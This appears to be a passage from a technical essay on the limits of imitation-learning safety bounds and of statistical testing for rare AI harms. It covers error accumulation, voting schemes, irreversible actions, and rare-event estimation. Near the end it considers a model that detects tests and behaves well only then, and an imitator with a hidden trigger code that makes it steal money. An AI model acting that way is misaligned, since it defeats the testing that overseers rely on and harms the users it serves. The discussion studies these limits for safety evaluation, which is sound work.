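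Whether the hazard rises or falls over time affects extrapolation from short tests. If an agent fails 1% of one-hour tasks, it would fail about 9.6% of ten-hour tasks with a constant hazard, about 4% with k = 0.6, and about 63% with k = 2. These differences are consistent with the linear growth in p ≤ p_H + Tε because ε is an average over the whole episode, so it is larger for long episodes if errors become more frequent towards the end.

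METR's tasks don't measure harm or distance from humans. An agent can fail harmlessly by giving up, or succeed by deleting a colleague's files. People also fail at long tasks, so a perfect imitator would too. The data do provide some evidence that copies given the same task tend to succeed or fail together, though only for ordinary task failures. Zhao cites an analysis in which all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

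### Errors that lead to more errors

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) directly varied the length of repetitive tasks with only one correct output and measured how often models got the whole sequence right. If errors at different positions were independent, the logarithm of the success rate would fall in a straight line as the sequence got longer. Instead, accuracy dropped abruptly, typically at a length between 10 and 300. This is far below the roughly 100,000 tokens or more that modern models can attend to, so the models hadn't reached their context limits.

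Hou and colleagues describe the cliff with a model from physics in which an error at any position makes errors at all other positions more likely. They acknowledge that this is only an effective description. In the physics model, any two positions affect each other, whereas in a language model each token depends only on earlier ones. The result is evidence against independent errors, at least in this kind of task.

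*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studied one possible cause, self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its earlier ones. In the experiments, models carried out long sequences of steps over many turns, with a limit on how many recent turns stayed in context. Models given fewer recent turns kept working correctly for longer, presumably because fewer of their past errors remained in context. Asking a model to check its own work did not fully solve the problem and used up context. Hiding the history worked because each step of the task depended only on the current state, so an agent that has to remember a promise from an hour ago couldn't use this remedy.

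A faithful imitator of many writers would also do this to some extent. Suppose 1% of writers are careless and make an error in 20% of their sentences, while everyone else makes one in 0.1% of theirs. The first sentence then has about a 0.3% chance of containing an error. If it does contain one, there is a 67% chance that the writer is careless, so the chance of an error in the next sentence rises to about 13%. An imitator that matches these probabilities makes errors in bursts, even though its distance from the mixture of writers is zero. Self-conditioning increases that distance only when a model's error rate rises more after a mistake than the mixture's would, or when its mistakes are unlike any that people make.

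The second case is the main concern in imitation theory, because ε covers only histories that humans produce. A language model trains on human text but has to continue its own, a mismatch that text-generation researchers call exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measures its effect by dividing the total extra loss over the first l tokens by the average error per step. The result is l if errors don't accumulate, and it could grow as l² in Ross and Bagnell's worst case. For example, if the average error were 0.1 over 100 tokens, the total extra loss without accumulation would be 10, and a measured total of 15 would mean 50% excess error.

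The paper concludes that errors do accumulate and that perplexity, the standard measure of prediction on human text, doesn't capture this. Models with less exposure bias also wrote more coherent and less repetitive text. These results cover the writing quality of language models from 2022 or earlier, so they don't show how fast harmful behaviour accumulates in current models.

### Entropy drift in long outputs

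A model's uncertainty can also show that its text is drifting away from human text. The entropy of its predictions at each position measures how unsure it is about the next token. For a perfect imitator, this entropy would average the same on its own text as on human text of the same length. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman et al., 2019) found that the entropy of generated text instead rose dramatically as the text went on. This happened with both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, even though the models were among the best of their time at predicting the next word. One plausible explanation is that an odd word creates an unfamiliar context, in which the model is less certain and chooses more odd words.

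Such a drift gives a lower bound on distance, as a detector does. The entropy of a prediction lies between zero and ln(v), where v is the number of possible tokens. Its average on the model's own text can therefore differ from its average on human text by at most ln(v) times the total variation distance between the two kinds of text up to that point. With 50,000 possible tokens, a rise of one nat means the distance is at least 1/10.8, or about 0.09. The true distance could be much larger, and an imitator could drift a long way without any change in entropy, for example by switching to an equally predictable subject.

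Braverman and colleagues also describe an adjustment to the model's predictions that corrects the drift and slightly improves its predictions of human text. So at least some of the drift in those models was an avoidable error that remained after training on the ordinary objective. But correcting the average entropy doesn't determine which words the model writes, and rambling text can have the same entropy as dangerous instructions.

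## What per-token error rate would keep the guarantee meaningful, and can it be reached or checked?

The gap between language models and human writers is at least 0.1 nats per token in published estimates. How small would it have to be? Suppose a developer wants an imitator to add at most 1% to the chance of any harm over a whole deployment of M episodes, each T tokens long. The coupling bound and the union bound together limit the added chance to M × T × ε, so the developer needs

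ε ≤ 0.01/(M × T).

A developer who instead knows the per-token forward KL divergence κ can apply Pinsker's inequality once to the total over all tokens. The resulting bound, √(M × T × κ/2), is at most 0.01 when κ ≤ 0.0002/(M × T). If the human never commits the harm, the tighter bound 1 − e^(−M × T × κ) applies, and κ can be about 50 times larger, roughly 0.01/(M × T).

| Deployment | Total tokens | Largest ε | Largest κ, by Pinsker | Largest κ, if the human never commits the harm |
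| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reply of 1,000 tokens | 10^3 | 10^(−5) | 2 × 10^(−7) | 10^(−5) |
| A million such replies | 10^9 | 10^(−11) | 2 × 10^(−13) | 10^(−11) |
| A billion such replies | 10^12 | 10^(−14) | 2 × 10^(−16) | 10^(−14) |
| A trillion such replies | 10^15 | 10^(−17) | 2 × 10^(−19) | 10^(−17) |

The lower rows describe real deployments. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models receive billions of queries every day. Three billion replies a day, at 1,000 tokens each, add up to about 10^15 tokens a year, which is the last row. The hacking exercises of July 2026, in which OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, would belong in the second row if 20,000 agents wrote 50,000 tokens each.

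A 1% limit on the chance of any harm at all is a standard for catastrophes. For ordinary mistakes, a developer might accept 1,000 harmful replies in a billion, in which case an ε of 10^(−9) is enough. The table shows only what a proof based on ε or κ alone would need, so an imitator that misses these targets by a wide margin can still be harmless.

### How much more data would it take?

In the original Chinchilla fit, the part of the gap due to limited data is proportional to the number of training tokens raised to the power −0.28. Each tenfold reduction in this part therefore takes about 3,700 times as much data.

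Suppose the target is 10^(−15) nats per token, which would cover ten billion replies if the human never commits the harm. The original estimate of the gap is about 0.25 nats, so it would have to shrink by a factor of 2.5 × 10^14. If the entire gap shrank at the rate for data scaling, this would take about 10^51 times as much text as the 1.4 trillion tokens Chinchilla trained on. That factor is larger than the number of atoms in the Earth, about 10^50. With the replication's larger exponent, the factor is about 10^39.

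Researchers fitted these curves over a few orders of magnitude, and nobody knows whether they hold for another fourteen, so this isn't a forecast. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exponent. Under the conditions of Foster and colleagues' theorem, the squared Hellinger distance can fall in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. Even then, the same reduction would take 2.5 × 10^14 times as much data, or about 44 quadrillion tokens from every person alive.

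### Rounding errors

A model's probabilities also depend on how the computer rounds numbers. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) compares two programs that run the same model, one for generating answers and one for training. The researchers generated 32 answers per question with the first program, then recalculated every token's probability with the second, using identical weights. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the two sets of probabilities differed, and the mismatch grew as the answers got longer. With FP16, another 16-bit format, the mismatch was about 24 times smaller.

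BF16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so rounding can change a number by up to about 0.4%. FP16 keeps eleven, which reduces the maximum to about 0.05%. Suppose rounding in BF16 moves every next-token probability up or down at random by as much as 0.4%. The total variation distance is then about 0.001 per token, which is a hundred times the ε in the table for a single reply.

KL divergence is less sensitive to rounding because it depends on the square of such small changes. The same rounding produces a KL divergence of about 2.5 millionths of a nat per token, which is within the loosest limit for one reply but 250 million times the limit for a billion replies. In double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, the KL divergence from a single rounding is negligible, but the rounding error itself is about 10^(−16), which is still larger than the ε in the last row. These figures count only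 one rounding of the final probabilities, whereas a real model rounds at every intermediate step.

Such tiny random changes are very unlikely to cause harm, but they mean that a bound proved for the model in the training program doesn't automatically apply to the version users talk to.

### Voting on small steps

Error rates can fall much faster when a system checks its own work. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A system that gets 1% of its moves wrong would fail after about 100 moves on average.

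The researchers used a separate call to a language model for each move. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and had to answer with the next move and the resulting position. The system collected answers until one was ahead of every other by three votes. It then passed the winning position to the next call.

Suppose each answer is wrong with probability e, all wrong answers are the same, and the system requires a lead of v votes. The wrong answer then wins with probability

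1/(1 + ((1 − e)/e)^v),

which is close to e^v when e is small. If e is one in 1,000, a lead of three reduces the error rate to about one in a billion per move. The chance of any error in a million moves is then about 0.1%. A lead of six gives 10^(−18), smaller than every ε in the table, and costs only about six calls per move. In the actual run, a small model called gpt-4.1-mini completed the whole puzzle without a mistake.

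Several features of the puzzle made this possible. Every move had one correct answer, so the system could tally votes by counting exact matches. The current position and the previous move contained everything needed to choose the next move. The researchers also knew the right answers in advance, so they could measure the error rate on a sample of moves and use it to choose the lead.

Imitating a person is different because there is often no single right answer. If a human writes "but" 60% of the time and "however" the rest of the time, an imitator that votes until one word leads by three writes "but" 77% of the time. Voting makes the imitator a less accurate copy, but it may also make it safer. If an imitator of a clerk approves 2% of fraudulent requests, and its errors on the same request are independent, with voting it would approve fewer than one in 100,000.

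Voting doesn't help with errors that the samples share. If one forged letterhead in fifty fools the imitator every time, every vote on that request is wrong and the error rate stays at 2%. Voting increases the error rate when the wrong answer is the more likely one. An imitator that is right 40% of the time on some request is right only 23% of the time if it samples until one answer leads by three votes. If the wrong answer is more likely at one step in a billion, no number of votes will bring the average error rate much below one in a billion.

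Meyerson and colleagues looked for shared errors by running the same 10,000 random moves twice, and no move went wrong both times. But independent errors at a rate of about one in 1,000 would produce only 0.01 such moves on average, so this check could easily have missed a rare shared fault. In the full run, which was a better test, the first two answers were both wrong on more moves than the one or two expected if errors were independent, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. The researchers reduced the problem by discarding badly formatted answers and very long ones, since about 10% of answers beyond roughly 700 tokens were wrong.

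Each vote also has to cover only a small piece of the task. If each move is right 99.9% of the time, a sequence of 10,000 moves is entirely right in about one attempt in 22,000, so complete solutions would almost never agree. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per vote. They leave open which important tasks can be divided finely enough. Voting is also harder with ordinary text, because two good answers rarely use the same words. The researchers suggest having another model judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but that model could have shared errors of its own.

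The strategy came from the prompt, so the experiment tested only whether the models could carry it out. With careful voting on each step, models will also carry out a harmful plan reliably. Meyerson and colleagues do see a safety benefit in giving each call a narrow job, because such a call is easier to audit and has less influence on the world.

### Counting only irreversible actions

Most of the tokens an agent writes can't hurt anyone directly. Suppose that harm can occur only through k irreversible actions per episode, such as sending money or deleting a file, and that the software around the imitator enforces this. Consider every history the imitator can reach before such an action. Let q be the human's largest chance of acting harmfully after any of these histories, and let ε_c be the largest total variation distance between the imitator's and the human's choices. The imitator's chance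 of harm at each action is then at most q + ε_c. Adding up the k actions gives

p ≤ k × (q + ε_c).

Over M episodes, the error contributes at most M × k × ε_c, so k replaces T in the budget. For a billion episodes of 100,000 tokens, the original budget requires an ε of 10^(−16). With five irreversible actions per episode, it allows an ε_c of 2 × 10^(−12), which is 20,000 times larger. If an action is a fifty-token command, ε_c covers the whole command.

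The drawback is that the bound must hold on the histories that the imitator reaches, and the human must behave well on those histories too. For example, an agent reads an invoice, copies the wrong account number into its notes, and pays that account fifty steps later. A human who saw only those notes would have paid it too, so ε_c can be zero even though the money goes to a stranger, and the harm appears in q instead. Testing the agent on notes that humans wrote would miss the problem, because the account number in those notes is nearly always right.

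A developer can reduce q by changing what happens at the irreversible action, for example by showing the original invoice again before every payment. Estimating ε_c requires people to say what they would do in situations the imitator created, as in DAgger. This is feasible for a sample of episodes, but if a person has to approve every irreversible action in the example, a billion episodes require five billion approvals.

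### Testing for harm directly

It would be hard to show that an imitator met one of these budgets, even if it did. Suppose the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 2 nats. Estimating the average loss to within 10^(−14) nats would then take about 4 × 10^28 tokens. The developer would also need to know how unpredictable human text is, to the same precision.

A developer can skip ε and κ and test for harm directly. If the chance of harm per episode is p, the chance that m independent test episodes are all harmless is (1 − p)^m. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/m, so m harmless episodes show with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/m. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on the reliability of reinforcement learning systems, gives the limit after m tests without failure as about 1 − δ^(1/m), at any confidence level 1 − δ. By this formula, about 45 episodes without failure show with 90%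 confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Even the million correct moves in the Towers of Hanoi show only that the error rate after voting is below about three in a million, assuming the moves count as independent tests.

To keep the chance of any harm below 1% over M episodes, p must be below 0.01/M. To show this, the developer would have to test the imitator on about 300 times as many episodes as it will ever run, without seeing any harm. For a billion episodes, that is about 300 billion tests.

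Butler and Finelli (1993) examined the same problem for conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered programs whose probability of failure must be as low as 10^(−7) to 10^(−9), and concluded that statistical methods could not establish such rates because they would require far too much testing. They found that this was also true of reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures found as engineers repair a program. They also questioned whether engineers could avoid the problem by assuming that separately written versions of a program fail independently.

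Littlewood and Strigini wrote in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that the requirements for critical software are often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours had prompted the 1993 paper. Showing such a rate with 95% confidence takes about three billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years on one machine.

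RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. Traffic in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher.

A Bayesian calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose that before testing, every value of p between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. After m clean tests, the chance that the next M episodes are also clean is

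(m + 1)/(m + M + 1).

The chance of a clean deployment is only about 50% when the deployment is as large as the test. To be 99% sure of a clean deployment, the developer needs about 99 times as many tests as deployed episodes. A developer with good prior reasons to expect a very small p needs fewer tests, but most of their confidence then comes from those reasons.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that, for any fixed limit on the number of independent trials, there is a harm rate below which a clean result gives no informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are. For example, a system that does harm once in a trillion episodes will pass a million tests 99.9999% of the time, and a system that never does harm will always pass them, so a clean result hardly distinguishes the two.

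A stricter judge that also counts borderline answers can raise the rate enough to measure, but the result is then a rate of borderline answers. The paper also considers a model that detects a test and uses one strategy throughout. The results then depend on that one choice, so more trials add little information.

### Testing the stages of a dangerous task

Testers can sometimes do much better if a harmful task has several stages. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests in which an agent starts each stage from a prepared position and tries to complete only that stage. Suppose there are four stages and the agent fails all ten attempts at each one. The researchers want to be 97.5% confident that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task.

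If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, so this record is enough for up to 169 attempts in deployment, counting each try at a single stage as one attempt. If the agent keeps the stages it has passed, it can retry each stage until it succeeds, so the same record is enough for only 10 attempts.

When failures erase all progress, the number of tests needed for a four-stage task grows only with the fourth root of the number of deployment attempts. By the researchers' formula, about 1,700 failed test attempts, split equally among the four stages, are enough for a billion deployment attempts at 95% confidence. When the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the number of tests needed grows in proportion to the number of deployment attempts.

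These savings require the strong assumption that the success rate from the prepared positions is an upper limit on the success rate after every history the agent can reach in deployment. A limit on the average isn't enough. Suppose a hidden factor, such as a jailbreak that happens to work, makes every attempt succeed in one campaign out of 100, and every attempt fails in the other 99. Separate tests of two stages would each find a success rate of 1%. Multiplying these rates gives a one in 10,000 chance of completing both stages, but the true chance is one in 100. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a similar example and point out that the tests don't check the assumption.

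### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating probabilities that are too small to measure by counting failures. They gave transformers of one, two and four layers random text from eight sources, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code, and estimated how often each model would rank a particular token as the most likely next token. The true probabilities, measured by running about 4.3 billion inputs, were between 10^(−9) and 10^(−5). Each method had to estimate them using only 65,536 runs.

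The best methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered source that triggers the chosen token more often, then corrects for how much rarer those inputs are in the original source. For example, if half of the altered inputs trigger the token and each is a million times less likely in the original source, the estimate is 5 × 10^(−7). The version that adjusted each position in the text separately did better on the smaller models, while one that took combinations of tokens into account did better on the larger models.

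A third method used the model's activations, the numbers it calculates just before it chooses a token. The method split each input's activations into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This produced about 4.3 billion artificial combinations from 65,536 inputs. It was less accurate than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling.

Wu and Hilton still consider methods of this type promising, because importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the behaviour. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. It is practically impossible to find an input that produces a given hash, but the hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

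Parulekar and Liu (2026) later found problems with the estimates in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, which used the same models and sources. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and so estimated their probability as zero. The method that recombines activations avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have in practice.

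Parulekar and Liu propose a method that reaches a rare event in stages. Each stage keeps the sets of activations that come closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and raises the threshold. If one tenth pass at each of nine stages, the estimated probability is 10^(−9). The estimates were closer to the truth on average than the older method's, but more scattered from token to token. For catastrophic risks, they suggest that developers may prefer the older method because it tends to overestimate, which is the safer error.

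All of this concerns single tokens in small models. Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of complete harmful answers from chat models with up to about 14 billion parameters. They started with 313 harmful requests with no special tricks. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most likely next token, but 74% of them produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request.

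To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, they altered the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change as in ordinary importance sampling. The results matched those of direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about 10^(−4). At that rate, only about one in twenty batches of 500 ordinary samples would contain a harmful answer. But rewording a request, even without any intent to evade the model's safeguards, could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

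Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest test queries, which lets them forecast failures that no test has shown, but their forecasts are rough. Their estimates of the chance that the highest-risk query produces a specific harmful output were typically off by a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical curve. Estimates of the chance of at least one harmful output were typically off by a factor of about 20 when the forecast used 1,000 test queries.

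The researchers tested forecasts for deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test set. Forecasting a trillion replies from a million test queries would require extrapolating by a factor of a million.

Extrapolation also works only if tests show some early sign of the failure. Suppose an imitator steals money only when a request contains a specific 20-character code, and otherwise behaves exactly like the human. Ordinary test queries would have no chance of leading to theft, so a forecast based on them would be zero. For models that behave well only during tests, Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of harm on a source of inputs broad enough to produce every possible input at least occasionally. But if the code is a random string of letters and digits, such a source might produce it with a probability of about 10^(−31), far below the smallest probabilities in their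 experiments, which were around 10^(−9).
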